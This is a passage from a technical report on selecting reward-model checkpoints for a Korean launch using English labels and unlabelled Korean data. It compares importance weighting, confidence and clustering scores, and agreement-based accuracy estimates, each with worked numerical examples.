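A related shortcut is to validate on one extra labelled domain. The organizers of VisDA, a contest in adapting image classifiers from rendered to real images, supplied a labelled validation set that matched neither the source nor the target (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019, *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*). The results of Le and colleagues show the risk of this approach. On Anthropic's data, choosing the model with the highest UltraFeedback accuracy from the eight trained on HelpSteer3 gave a result 5.8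 points below the best of the eight, a much larger gap than choosing by source accuracy left. On UltraFeedback, choosing by accuracy on Anthropic's data left a gap of 2.8 points.

### Importance-weighted cross-validation

Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, correct for a known change in the inputs. Their method takes a model, labelled source data and the density ratio

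w(x) = p_T(x) / p_S(x),

which is how much more common an input x is in the target domain than in the source domain. For a reward model, x is the prompt together with both responses. The output is an estimate of target accuracy:

estimate = (1/N) Σ w(x) · 1[r(preferred) > r(rejected)].

In the example, a short prompt gets a weight of 30/90 = 1/3 and a long one gets 70/10 = 7. Among 1,000 English pairs, A is right on 720 of the 900 short ones and 55 of the 100 long ones, so its estimated accuracy is (720/3 + 55 × 7)/1,000 = 62.5%. B's is 68.4%. Both estimates match the true Korean accuracies, and the team now picks B.

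The correction works because p_S(x) × w(x) = p_T(x), so averaging weighted results over source inputs is the same as averaging unweighted ones over target inputs. Sugiyama and colleagues prove that the leave-one-out version is unbiased for models trained on one fewer example. The proof assumes covariate shift and a known, finite density ratio, but it holds for any model and any loss, so it applies to pairwise accuracy. In 1,000 runs of a toy regression problem, settings chosen by the weighted method had an average test error of 0.077, compared with 0.356 for ordinary cross-validation and 0.069 for the best possible choice.

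The price is precision, since 100 long pairs now carry 70% of the total weight. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

(Σ w)² / Σ w² = 1,000² / 5,000 = 200.

The standard error of A's estimate rises from 1.3 points to about 3.5. If A and B make their mistakes independently, the team still has about an 11% chance of picking A. With 40 candidates, the team is more likely to pick one that scored well by luck. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes an extreme case in classifiers, where a long hyperparameter search could select a model because it happened to get two minority validation examples right.

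Sugiyama and colleagues stabilize training by raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1, and a team could try the same in validation. In the example, taking the square root of each weight increases the effective sample size to 615. But the estimates, now divided by the sum of the new weights, become 71.6% for A and 71.3% for B, so the team would pick A again.

### How the weights fail

In practice the team has to estimate the density ratio. It can train a classifier to tell English inputs from Korean ones and turn its probabilities into weights:

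w(x) = (n_S / n_T) × P(target | x) / P(source | x),

where n_S and n_T are the numbers of source and target inputs used to train the classifier. This works when the two kinds of input overlap. With two languages, the classifier will be almost perfect, whether it works on the text or on a model's embeddings, the internal vectors that represent the text.

Suppose n_S and n_T are equal, and the classifier gives 999 of the 1,000 held-out English pairs a 0.1% probability of being Korean. The last pair quotes a long passage of Korean and gets 99%. The weights are about 0.001 for each of the 999 and 99 for the last one, so the effective sample size is about 1. The average weight is 0.1, but it should be 1 if the weights are correct, so checking the average is a quick way to spot the problem. On the VisDA data, selecting by importance weighting gave a classifier with 54.7% accuracy, while selecting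 by source accuracy gave one with 66.4%. You et al. blamed unstable weights of this kind.

Using only prompt length, topic and similar categories would avoid the collapse, as long as a checkpoint is equally accurate in both languages within each category.

Under concept shift, even perfect weights can give misleading estimates. Suppose Korean users reverse the English preference on every long pair. A's accuracy on those pairs becomes 45% and B's becomes 34%, so their overall Korean accuracies are 55.5% and 46.0%. The weighted estimates are still 62.5% and 68.4%, so the team picks B and loses 9.5 points of accuracy. If the team had used source accuracy, it would have picked the better model by luck. The database fault studied by Leest and colleagues had a similar effect. Importance weighting gave more weight to truly inactive users, who were more likely to leave than the active users the fault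 had hidden. When the fault coincided with a real drop in activity, importance weighting had an error of 0.11, compared with 0.06 for assuming no change.

### Deep embedded validation

You and colleagues developed deep embedded validation (DEV) to reduce the overlap problem. It computes the weights from each candidate's own features, the vectors that feed its final layer, because domain adaptation tends to bring the two domains closer together there. The inputs are a candidate model, labelled source data in separate training and validation sets, and unlabelled target data. The steps are:

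1. Compute the candidate's features for all three sets.
2. Train a small classifier M on the source training features and the target features, so that M(f) is the probability that features f come from the source.
3. Give each source validation example the weight w = (n_S / n_T) × (1 − M(f)) / M(f).
4. Multiply each example's loss by its weight. Call the list of weighted losses L and the list of weights W.
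5. Compute

DEV = mean(L) + η × (mean(W) − 1), where η = −Cov(L, W) / Var(W).

The method estimates each candidate's loss on the target domain, and the team selects the candidate with the lowest estimate. For a reward model, the loss can be 1 for a wrongly ranked pair and 0 for a correct one. The team would also have to decide how to combine the features of the two responses, such as by joining the two vectors.

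The term with η is a control variate, a correction based on a quantity whose average is known. Here that quantity is the weight, which should average 1. If the weights in a sample average more than 1, the sample has too many heavily weighted examples, and the weighted loss is probably off as well. Suppose the 1,000 English pairs happen to include 110 long ones instead of 100. The average weight is then 1.067, and A's estimated error is 40.6% instead of the true 37.5%. In this case η is −0.4625, and the correction brings the estimate back to 37.5%. The correction adjusts for the surplus of long pairs, but A's accuracy on long prompts is still estimated from just 110 labels. Musgrave and colleagues print the formula for η without its minus sign, which in this example would raise the estimate to 43.7%.

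DEV can still fail when the features separate the domains. With the 999 tiny weights and the single large one, the estimated error is close to 0% if the checkpoint ranks the heavily weighted pair correctly and close to 100% if it doesn't. A source-only reward model is especially prone to this failure because it hasn't been adapted to bring the languages' features closer together.

DEV also assumes that the same features imply the same preference in both domains, so its estimate can be wrong even when the domains overlap well. In the 250-word example, the length-based model's features look identical in English and Korean, so every weight is about 1. DEV would therefore estimate an error of 0%, even though the model ranks every Korean pair wrongly.

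Musgrave and colleagues note that DEV's scores have no upper or lower limit, and that η can become very large when the weights barely vary. Their variant, DEVN, divides the weights by the largest one and then shifts them to average 1:

V = W / max(W), and new weights = V − mean(V) + 1.

The new weights lie between 0 and 2, which prevents extreme scores. But their average is exactly 1, so the term with η is always zero, leaving the ordinary source loss plus the covariance between V and the loss. In the example, the weights become 0.90 for short prompts and 1.86 for long ones, far from the correct 1/3 and 7. DEVN scores A at 0.246 and B at 0.275, so it picks A, as source accuracy does.

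### Reverse validation

Reverse validation, as Musgrave and colleagues describe it, tests a training recipe by running it in both directions. It uses labelled source data (here, English pairs) and unlabelled target data (Korean pairs). The team first trains a model by unsupervised domain adaptation from English to Korean and uses it to label the Korean pairs. It then trains a second model from Korean to English, treating those Korean labels as real and the English pairs as unlabelled. The recipe's score is the second model's accuracy on the true English labels.

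This doubles the training and normally compares whole runs, so the team needs another validator to choose a checkpoint within a run. It can also give a high score to a model that is consistently wrong. The length-based model would label the longer answer in every Korean pair as better, and a second model trained on those labels would learn that longer is better. Because that rule is correct in English, the recipe would get a perfect score even though it gets every Korean pair wrong.

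## Selecting by confidence and clustering on unlabelled target data

Some validators need only the candidate model and unlabelled target data. Researchers developed them for image classifiers, which give each image a probability for every class. Suppose a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs has to label drawings. Even without labels for the drawings, a developer can check whether the classifier gives one class a high probability for each drawing, and whether drawings it represents similarly get the same label.

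### Confidence and diversity

The simplest score is average entropy. If p_i is the classifier's vector of probabilities for target image i, and there are N images,

entropy = (1/N) Σ H(p_i), where H(p) = −Σ p_j ln p_j.

With two classes, the entropy H is ln 2 (about 0.693) for a 50–50 prediction and 0 for a certain one. The developer picks the model with the lowest average H. This assumes low-density separation, meaning that few images lie near the true boundary between classes, so a good model should rarely be uncertain.

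As Musgrave and colleagues note, a model that confidently puts every image in the same class gets a perfect score. Saito, Kim and colleagues (2021) give a less obvious example of failure in *Tune it the Right Way*. They drew source data from two Gaussian clouds, one per class, and made target data by moving one of the clouds. A small network trained to align the two domains confidently assigned many target points to the wrong class. Selecting by entropy would pick this network over a better one trained on source data alone.

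InfoMax adds a term for diversity:

InfoMax = H(p̄) − (1/N) Σ H(p_i),

where p̄ is the average of all the predictions. The score is highest when every prediction is certain and the classes come up equally often, so a model that always gives the same answer no longer does well. But the target classes have to be roughly balanced, and Hu, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Mixed Samples as Probes for Unsupervised Model Selection in Domain Adaptation*, consider this too strict when class frequencies can shift. If 90% of the drawings show cats, a perfect classifier scores 0.325, while one that confidently calls half of them dogs scores 0.693. A classifier that swaps every cat and dog scores the same as a perfect one.

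Batch nuclear-norm maximization (BNM) began as a training method, and Musgrave and colleagues turned it into a validator. It stacks the predictions into a matrix P, with one row per image and one column per class, and computes the nuclear norm ‖P‖*, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. These values measure how strongly the matrix stretches vectors in different directions. For two images, the predictions (1, 0) and (0, 1) give 2, predicting (1, 0) twice gives 1.41, and predicting (0.5, 0.5) twice gives 1. BNM therefore favors confident and varied predictions. It relies on much the same assumptions as InfoMax and, like InfoMax, cannot detect swapped labels. *Diffusion-Driven Progressive Target Manipulation for Source-Free Domain Adaptation* (2025) uses the nuclear norm to choose among its image classifiers.

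### Clusters and boundaries

Soft neighborhood density (SND), which Saito and colleagues proposed, looks at how target examples group together. The steps are:

1. Take the model's predicted probabilities for each target example as a vector, and scale it to length 1.
2. Compute the similarity S_ij between every two examples as the inner product of their vectors.
3. For each example i, turn its similarities to all the others into weights P_ij, proportional to exp(S_ij / 0.05) and adding up to 1. Dividing by such a small number makes distant examples almost irrelevant.
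4. Compute the entropy of each example's weights, average over all examples, and select the model with the highest result.

High entropy is good here because it means an example has many equally close neighbors. Saito and colleagues assume that neighbors belong to the same class. A model that gives the same output for every example gets the highest possible score, so they require the model to be well trained on the source data.

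ClassAMI, from Musgrave and colleagues, compares the model's predictions with clusters in its features. It runs k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of k centers, and then computes the adjusted mutual information between the clusters and the predicted classes. In its usual form this is

AMI = (I − E[I]) / (½(H_class + H_cluster) − E[I]),

where I measures how much an example's cluster reveals about its predicted class, and E[I] is the amount to expect by chance. A perfect match gives 1. V-measure makes a similar comparison without the correction for chance. It combines homogeneity, which is 1 if each cluster contains a single predicted class, with completeness, which is 1 if each class falls in a single cluster:

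V = 2hc / (h + c), where h = 1 − H(class | cluster) / H(class) and c = 1 − H(cluster | class) / H(cluster).

Both scores are reliable only if the clusters correspond to the true classes. If the drawings cluster by pencil and ink instead, a classifier that labels every pencil drawing a cat and every ink drawing a dog gets a perfect score.

Hu and colleagues designed MixVal to test neighborhoods and boundaries together. It treats the model's own predictions on target images as labels. It blends random pairs of images, λx_i + (1 − λ)x_j, blends their labels in the same proportions, and checks how often the model's prediction for the blend matches the blended label. Blends within one predicted class test whether each neighborhood is consistent, and blends across predicted classes test whether the boundary has a wide margin. MixVal ranks the candidates on each test and picks the one with the best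 average rank. A model whose boundary is smooth and has a wide margin can pass both tests even if the boundary is in the wrong place.

Yang, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Evaluate Domain Adaptation Models Without Target-Domain Labels?*, combine three measures in their Transfer Score:

Transfer Score = −U + Hopkins + M / ln K.

K is the number of classes and M is the InfoMax score. U measures how unevenly the final layer divides the feature space. Each class has a weight vector, and U is the average squared difference between the angles separating these vectors and the ideal angle, arccos(−1/(K − 1)). The Hopkins statistic compares two sets of distances, those from random points to the nearest real feature and those between real features, and is high when the features form tight clumps. Yang and colleagues point out that it can also be high when all the features form one clump, or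 when the classifier's boundary cuts through a dense region, so they add M. The score assumes balanced classes that form distinct clusters, and it doesn't change if two equally common labels are swapped.

### The same scores for a reward model

The derivation below is original to this report. A reward model comparing two responses is a classifier with two classes, "the first response wins" and "the second response wins". Their probabilities are p = σ(z) and 1 − p, where the lead z is the first response's reward minus the second's.

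The order of the responses is arbitrary, so count each pair in both orders. It then contributes two predictions, (p, 1 − p) and (1 − p, p), which average to (½, ½) whatever p is. The average over all pairs is therefore also (½, ½), and the diversity term is ln 2 for every reward model:

InfoMax = ln 2 − average entropy.

Only entropy is left. The same happens to the nuclear norm. For n pairs, P has 2n rows and two columns, and its singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of PᵀP. Both diagonal entries of that matrix are Σ(p² + (1 − p)²), and both off-diagonal entries are Σ2p(1 − p). The eigenvalues of such a matrix are the sum and the difference of the two entries. The sum is Σ(p + (1 − p))² = n, and the difference is Σ(p − (1 − p))² = Σ(2p − 1)². So

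‖P‖* = √n + √(Σ(2p − 1)²).

The first term is the same for every reward model, and the second grows as predictions move away from 50%. BNM also measures only confidence.

This has two awkward consequences. A reward model gets the same score as its exact negation, which multiplies every reward by −1 and reverses every ranking. And multiplying all the rewards by ten improves the score without changing any ranking. Take three Korean pairs in which users prefer the first response:

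| Reward model | Leads of the preferred response | Pairs ranked correctly | Average entropy | InfoMax | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 1, −0.5 | 2 of 3 | 0.537 | 0.156 | 2.656 |
| Negated | −2, −1, 0.5 | 1 of 3 | 0.537 | 0.156 | 2.656 |
| Original × 10 | 20, 10, −5 | 2 of 3 | 0.014 | 0.680 | 3.456 |
| Negated × 10 | −20, −10, 5 | 1 of 3 | 0.014 | 0.680 | 3.456 |

The last model does much better than the first on all three scores, although it ranks fewer pairs correctly. Each pair affects the scores only through the size of its lead, so reversing a model's ranking on any subset of the pairs, such as those with long prompts, would leave the scores unchanged, just as exact negation does.

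Listing the longer answer first in each pair would make the diversity term vary again, but InfoMax would then favor models that choose the longer answer about half the time. That would be a mistake in population A, where people choose the longer answer 70% of the time. InfoMax would also still give a model the same score as one that makes the opposite choice on every pair.

In *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) found that scores combining confidence with the spread of predictions across classes generally worked best for image classifiers, and that the nuclear norm was the most robust. These scores lose their measure of spread when applied to preference pairs.

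### Clustering scores for preference pairs

SND has the opposite problem with scale. Dividing every reward by 1,000 brings all the predictions close to 50–50, so their vectors almost coincide and SND approaches its maximum. For the original model in the table, SND rises from 0.72 to about 1.61. Negating every reward does not change SND, because swapping the two probabilities in every prediction leaves the similarities unchanged.

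To use ClassAMI or V-measure, the team needs a feature vector for each pair, such as the difference between the final-layer vectors of the two responses. Multiplying the rewards by ten does not change either score, because the predicted winners stay the same. Negating the scoring layer does not change them either, because it only swaps the names of the two classes. A bigger worry is that if length is the most prominent difference between responses, k-means may separate the pairs whose first answer is longer from those whose second answer is longer. The long-answer model would match these clusters perfectly, even in population B, where its accuracy is 30%.

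MixVal scores also stay the same when the rewards are negated or multiplied by a constant. Text can't be blended like pixels, so the team would have to blend vectors. If it blends the final-layer differences, the lead of a blend is the weighted average of the two leads. Two pairs with the same predicted winner then always blend into a third with that winner, so every reward model scores 100% on the neighborhood test. On the boundary test, a model scores 100% if its leads are all the same size and lower if they are uneven, but evenness has no obvious connection with accuracy.

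In the Transfer Score, the ideal angle between two class vectors is 180 degrees. With the same difference vectors, a reward model's two class vectors point in exactly opposite directions, so U is zero for every candidate. M depends only on confidence. The Hopkins statistic ignores the scoring layer, so it has the same value for a reward model and its negation.

### Two partial remedies

English labels make it easy to catch a fully negated model. The team could set a floor, for example by discarding checkpoints whose English accuracy is more than two points below the best, and then choose among the rest by confidence. In the first section's table of four invented checkpoints, this removes the unsupervised-adaptation checkpoint, which is also the worst in Korean at 61.3%. The other three range from 66.0% to 70.5% in Korean, and raw confidence could easily favor the lowest, the ERM model from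 the end of the epoch, because longer training tends to make a model more confident. The Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as correct leads grow.

A floor also fails to rule out a checkpoint that is right in English and wrong in Korean. The length-based model in the 250-word example is one such checkpoint, and it could be equally confident in both languages.

Temperature calibration corrects for the scale of the rewards. The team divides a checkpoint's leads by a number T, chosen to minimize the loss on held-out English pairs. Multiplying the rewards by ten also multiplies the best T by ten, so the probabilities don't change. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) explains that choices in a Bradley–Terry model depend only on the ratio of reward weights to temperature, so choice data can't separate the two without a further constraint.

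Some adjustment of this kind is needed before comparing recipes, because raw confidence is often unreliable even without a change of domain. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports errors from 5% to 27% for three models on one benchmark. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used half of a benchmark to fit a curve from reward differences to confidence, and measured an error of 2.8% on the other half, compared with 8.8% for a well-known older reward model. Both halves came from the same benchmark, so the test doesn't show whether the fit would carry over to a new domain.

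The most direct evidence on that point comes from LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. For a reward model that judges summaries, they machine-translated the English test data into French, Spanish and German and kept the original labels.

| Translated part | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.3% | 14.5% |
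| Prompts only | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| Responses only | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Prompts and responses | 64.4% | 19.8% |

LeVine and colleagues also replaced, inserted or deleted words at random. With light damage to the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence, which left the model overconfident. With heavy damage, confidence fell to match accuracy, and calibration became excellent. Translation had an effect similar to light damage, and a launch in Korean might too. They did not first fit a temperature on English data, but a fixed temperature can't correct an error that changes with distance from the training data.

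Calibration does not solve the negation problem within Korean, because a calibrated model has the same entropy whether it assigns 80% probability to the wrong answer or to the right one.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A more ambitious approach is to estimate each checkpoint's Korean accuracy and select the highest. The simplest estimate is average confidence, the mean of max(p, 1 − p). If a checkpoint is calibrated in Korean, this equals its accuracy. Difference of confidence, one of the methods that Deng and colleagues compare, starts from source accuracy and subtracts the fall in average confidence:

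estimate = source accuracy − (source confidence − target confidence).

Suppose a checkpoint has 78% English accuracy, and its average confidence is 82% in English and 74% in Korean. Its estimated Korean accuracy is 70%, the English accuracy minus the 8-point drop in confidence. If the team multiplies the rewards by a large number without recalibrating, both confidences approach 100% and the estimate rises towards 78%.

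*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes average thresholded confidence (ATC), which avoids this problem. ATC finds the threshold at which the share of source examples with higher confidence equals the source accuracy. The share of target examples above that threshold is the estimated target accuracy. For a reward model, the size of the lead can serve as the confidence. Suppose the model's English accuracy is 78%, and 78% of English pairs have a lead of more than 0.3. If 69% of Korean pairs also have a lead of more than 0.3, the estimated Korean accuracy is 69%. Multiplying the rewards by ten raises the threshold to 3 and leaves the estimate unchanged. Negating the rewards reduces English accuracy to 22%, which raises the threshold and lowers the estimate.

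ATC handles both problems in the table of three pairs because it uses the English labels. But it can't detect a reversal that occurs only in Korean, so its estimate would stay at 69% even if Korean users disagreed with the model on most pairs. Also, if a checkpoint's Korean leads are all close to zero, ATC estimates its accuracy at near 0%, although random guessing between two answers would be right half the time.

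On a range of image and text classifiers, Garg and colleagues' estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The researchers also generalised the point about populations A and B. They proved that, without restrictions on the classifier, a team can work out its target accuracy only if the team's assumptions determine the labelling rule in the target domain.

A reward model's confidence gives some information about its mistakes. When Peng and colleagues kept only the half of the pairs with the largest reward differences, accuracy rose from under 80% to 87%. Confidence is harder to use for comparing models. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, found that better-calibrated reward models tend to have higher benchmark accuracy, but the correlation is imperfect, and measuring calibration requires labels.

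Some confidence scores for classifiers don't make sense for rewards. Energy, for example, is computed from the raw outputs as −ln(e^r(a) + e^r(b)) for a pair with rewards r(a) and r(b). LeVine and colleagues used it with moderate success to flag translated pairs. But adding 10 to all of a checkpoint's rewards lowers its energy by 10 without changing any preference, so average energy is useless for comparing checkpoints.

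A team that already has a favorite checkpoint might ask only whether it is much worse in Korean than in English. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) trains a small model on labelled source data to predict from confidence signals whether each of a classifier's answers is correct. A statistical test then compares the predictions for source and target data, and returns "suitable" if the estimated drop in accuracy is reliably smaller than a chosen margin and "inconclusive" otherwise. With a satellite-image classifier, the filter detected every drop of more than three percentage points. Pouget and colleagues warn that the correctness predictions may be badly calibrated on target data, and suggest adjusting the margin to compensate.

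Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, argue that all these methods are weak because they rely on the outputs of the model under test, whose biases grow as the data shift. They add a general image-and-text model as an outside reference. After adjusting its temperature to bring its predictions close to the classifier's, they average the two models' predictions, giving more weight to the more confident model. They measure how well the classifier agrees with this average, and use a threshold from labelled source data to turn agreement into an accuracy estimate.

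Across 18 sets of test data, the estimates were off by 6.5 percentage points on average, compared with 6.7 for the next-best method. The team's three remaining checkpoints are only 4.5 points apart in Korean. Errors of 6.5 points wouldn't change their order if every checkpoint had the same error, but errors that differ between recipes could easily change which checkpoint ranks first.

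## Selecting by agreement between models

The scores in the previous section mostly measure each candidate on its own. The team can also compare its 40 checkpoints with each other by counting how often any two score the same response higher in a Korean pair. This requires no labels, and under one strong assumption the team can work out each checkpoint's accuracy from the counts.

### From agreement rates to accuracies

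The assumption is that models make independent errors, so knowing that one model ranked a pair wrongly doesn't change the chance that another did too. Two models agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are a and b, their agreement rate A is

A = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), which rearranges to (2a − 1)(2b − 1) = 2A − 1.

The quantity 2a − 1 is a model's edge over guessing. It is 0 for a model that is right half the time and 1 for a perfect one.

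One agreement rate can't determine two accuracies, but three models give three equations with three unknowns. Suppose reward models P and Q agree on 0.62 of the Korean pairs, P and R on 0.59, and Q and R on 0.56. The products of their edges are then 0.24, 0.18 and 0.12. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the last leaves the square of P's edge:

0.24 × 0.18 / 0.12 = 0.36.

So P's edge is 0.6, which makes Q's 0.4 and R's 0.3. Their accuracies are therefore 0.80, 0.70 and 0.65. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, 2015) shows that unlabelled data can give exact error rates when classifiers' errors are independent. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error of P's accuracy would be about 4 percentage points, but unlabelled pairs are easy to collect, and 100,000 of them would reduce the standard error to about 0.4 points.

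The equations have a second solution. Edges of −0.6, −0.4 and −0.3 give the same three products but imply accuracies of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.35, all worse than chance. Horvitz, Mitchell and colleagues add a constraint to their estimation method because of this ambiguity. People usually resolve it by assuming that most of the models beat chance. This assumption is safe in English, where the team can check it, but it fails in Korean if users there want the opposite of what the English annotators wanted.

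For larger sets of models, *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) uses the covariance matrix of the classifiers' outputs. Each off-diagonal entry is the product of two entries of a single vector, which has one entry per classifier. Sorting this vector's entries ranks the classifiers by accuracy, but its sign is ambiguous, so the ranking could be reversed.

### When models share their mistakes

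The team's checkpoints are unlikely to make independent errors, because many share a base model and all learned from English preference data. One bias they may share is a preference for longer answers, which *Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists among the known biases of language models that act as judges.

Suppose the two answers differ greatly in length in 20% of the Korean pairs. On those pairs, P, Q and R all choose the longer answer, which users prefer half the time. On the other 80%, the three models have the same accuracies as before and make independent errors. The agreement rates rise to 0.696, 0.672 and 0.648 because the models always agree on the first 20%. The models' accuracies fall, but solving the equations gives higher estimates than before. The last two columns of the table show what happens if only Q and R have this bias toward longer answers.

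| Model | True accuracy, all three biased | Estimate | True accuracy, only Q and R biased | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 74.0% | 83.7% | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| Q | 66.0% | 79.0% | 66.0% | 81.4% |
| R | 62.0% | 75.5% | 62.0% | 73.6% |

If all three models have the bias, every estimate is about 10 to 14 points too high, but the order is still correct. If only Q and R have it, the best model, P, comes last, because the equations treat agreement between Q and R as evidence that both are accurate and that P isn't. A team that selected Q instead of P would lose 14 points of accuracy.

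A fourth model allows a partial check of whether the errors are independent. If they are, multiplying the two couples' values of 2A − 1 gives the same product for all three ways of splitting the four models into two couples. When the fully biased case gains a model that is right on 75% of the pairs without a large gap, the three products are 0.125, 0.124 and 0.130. With 1,000 pairs, each product has a standard error of about 0.015, so the check would probably miss a bias that inflates the estimates by 10 points or more.

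Models with nothing in common can also make correlated errors, because some pairs are harder than others. If three models are always right on the easy half of the pairs and guess independently on the hard half, each has 75% accuracy. Any two also agree 75% of the time, so the formula estimates their accuracy at 85%. Disagreement among users can also make the formula overestimate accuracy. If 70% of users prefer one response in every pair, three models that always predict the majority's choice agree completely. The formula estimates their accuracy at 100%, but they match an individual user's choice only 70% of the time.

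### Agreement on the line

Agreement can also be used to check whether English accuracy is a reasonable guide to Korean accuracy. In many tests on image classifiers, a straight line related source accuracy to target accuracy, but fitting that line requires target labels. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) instead plotted pairs of classifiers' agreement on source data against their agreement on target data. They used hundreds of neural networks and more than 20 benchmarks, nearly all for images.

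Whenever the accuracies fell close to a line, so did the agreement rates, and the two lines had almost the same slope and intercept. For satellite images from later years, the slopes were 0.952 for accuracy and 0.954 for agreement. On one reproduction of the CIFAR-10 photographs, however, the slopes were 0.768 and 0.839, a statistically significant difference. When the accuracies didn't fit a line, the agreement rates didn't either. For tissue images from a new hospital, R² was 0.26 for accuracy and 0.23 for agreement.

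This suggests a simple procedure. The team computes agreement rates between its checkpoints in English and in Korean, transforms them to the probit scale and fits a line. If the fit is good, it applies the same line to each checkpoint's English accuracy:

Φ⁻¹(Korean accuracy) = slope × Φ⁻¹(English accuracy) + intercept,

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit transformation. With a slope of 0.9 and an intercept of −0.2, a checkpoint with 78% accuracy in English gets an estimate of 69% in Korean. Baek and colleagues call this method ALine-S. As long as the slope is positive, it ranks the checkpoints exactly as English accuracy does, so it can support that choice but never change it.

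ALine-D can change the order because it also uses each model's own agreement rates. For every pair of models i and j, it sets up the equation

½(t_i + t_j) = Φ⁻¹(A_T) + slope × [½(s_i + s_j) − Φ⁻¹(A_S)],

where s and t are source and target accuracies on the probit scale, and A_S and A_T are the pair's agreement rates in the two domains. It then finds the values of t that fit all the equations best. If two checkpoints agree more in Korean than the line predicts, both get higher estimates. That would be a mistake if they agree because both fall back on length when they don't understand the Korean.

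On the satellite images, ALine-D's estimates were off by an average of 1.3 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for ATC, which counts predictions whose confidence is above a threshold. On the tissue images, where there was no line, the errors were 5.5 points for ALine-D and 11.9 for ATC. Baek and colleagues also tested checkpoints from a single training run, which is closer to the team's situation. The average error there was 2.2 points on a new set of CIFAR-10 photographs and 3.6 on a new set of ImageNet photographs. Estimates this accurate would be good enough to identify a badly failing checkpoint, but not to rank close ones reliably.

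There is no proof that the two lines must match. They matched for neural networks but not for other classifiers, such as random forests, and the tests didn't include reward models. Concept shift would also break the link undetected. If Korean users reversed their preferences on every pair, the Korean accuracies would change, but the agreement rates would stay the same.

### Choosing the model closest to the ensemble

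Hu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Model Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, propose a method that doesn't try to estimate accuracy. Ensemble-based validation (EnsV) has two steps:

1. Average the predicted probabilities of all the candidates for each target example, and treat the most probable class as the label.
2. Measure how often each candidate matches these labels, and select the one that matches most often.

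It requires no source data and no further training. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) includes EnsV among the existing methods it compares against.

Hu and colleagues describe EnsV as certified to avoid the worst candidate. Their proof concerns the log loss, −log p, where p is the probability that a model gives the correct label. Because this function is convex, the loss of the average prediction is never higher than the models' average loss, which is never higher than the worst model's loss. For example, if three reward models assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 to the response that users prefer, the average probability is 0.567, with a loss of 0.57. The models' average loss is 0.74, and the worst model's loss is 1.61.

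This shows that the ensemble has a lower loss than the worst candidate. It doesn't show that the candidate closest to the ensemble is better than the worst one, and it doesn't cover accuracy. In a small example that illustrates the difference, three reward models judge ten Korean pairs, always giving a probability of 0.7 to the response they choose.

| Model | Pairs it gets wrong | Accuracy | Match with the ensemble |
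|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Y | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 60% | 90% |
| Z | 5 | 90% | 60% |

When the models are equally confident, the ensemble follows the majority. X and Y outvote Z on the first four pairs, and X and Z outvote Y on the fifth, so the ensemble makes the same choices as X. The proof still holds, since the ensemble's average loss of 0.60 is lower than X's 0.78. But EnsV selects X, the worst of the three models, which leaves a selection gap of 40 points.

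In experiments with image classifiers, EnsV did much better than this. It never chose the worst candidate in 131 standard adaptation tasks, while entropy chose it 15 times and soft neighborhood density 33 times. Selecting by source accuracy chose the worst candidate in 16 of 110 tasks. On Office-Home, a set of photographs and drawings of everyday objects, EnsV's selections averaged 70.4% accuracy, compared with 70.7% for the best candidates and 60.3% for the worst. Most tasks compared seven settings of one hyperparameter for one adaptation method. Hu and colleagues also tested a pool of 28 candidates, adding worse and worse models to the best one, and EnsV's choice stayed above the median. They warn that the method may work poorly when most candidates are poor, there are only two candidates, or all of them perform about equally well.

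If six of the team's ten training runs use ERM, ERM checkpoints supply 24 of the 40 votes, and the ensemble will tend to favor them whether or not they are better in Korean. Taking one checkpoint from each run and giving each recipe equal weight would remove that advantage. The team should also calibrate the checkpoints first, or count each model's choice as one vote, so that a model whose rewards have been multiplied by ten doesn't dominate the average.

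### Modelling the dependence between judges

A team can try to estimate how models depend on one another instead of assuming they are independent. The older approach, which Dawid and Skene introduced in 1979, treats the correct label as a hidden variable. An algorithm alternates between guessing the labels from the judges' votes and estimating each judge's error rates from those guesses. It assumes that the judges' votes are independent given the correct label.

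Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, drop that assumption. They studied language models prompted to answer a yes-or-no question about an item, with votes J_1 to J_K coded as 1 or 0. Given the correct label y, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to

exp(Σ h_j J_j + Σ W_jk J_j J_k),

where the second sum runs over pairs of judges. The number h_j controls how readily judge j votes 1. A positive W_jk makes judges j and k more likely to vote 1 together, and a negative one makes this less likely. This is an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets.

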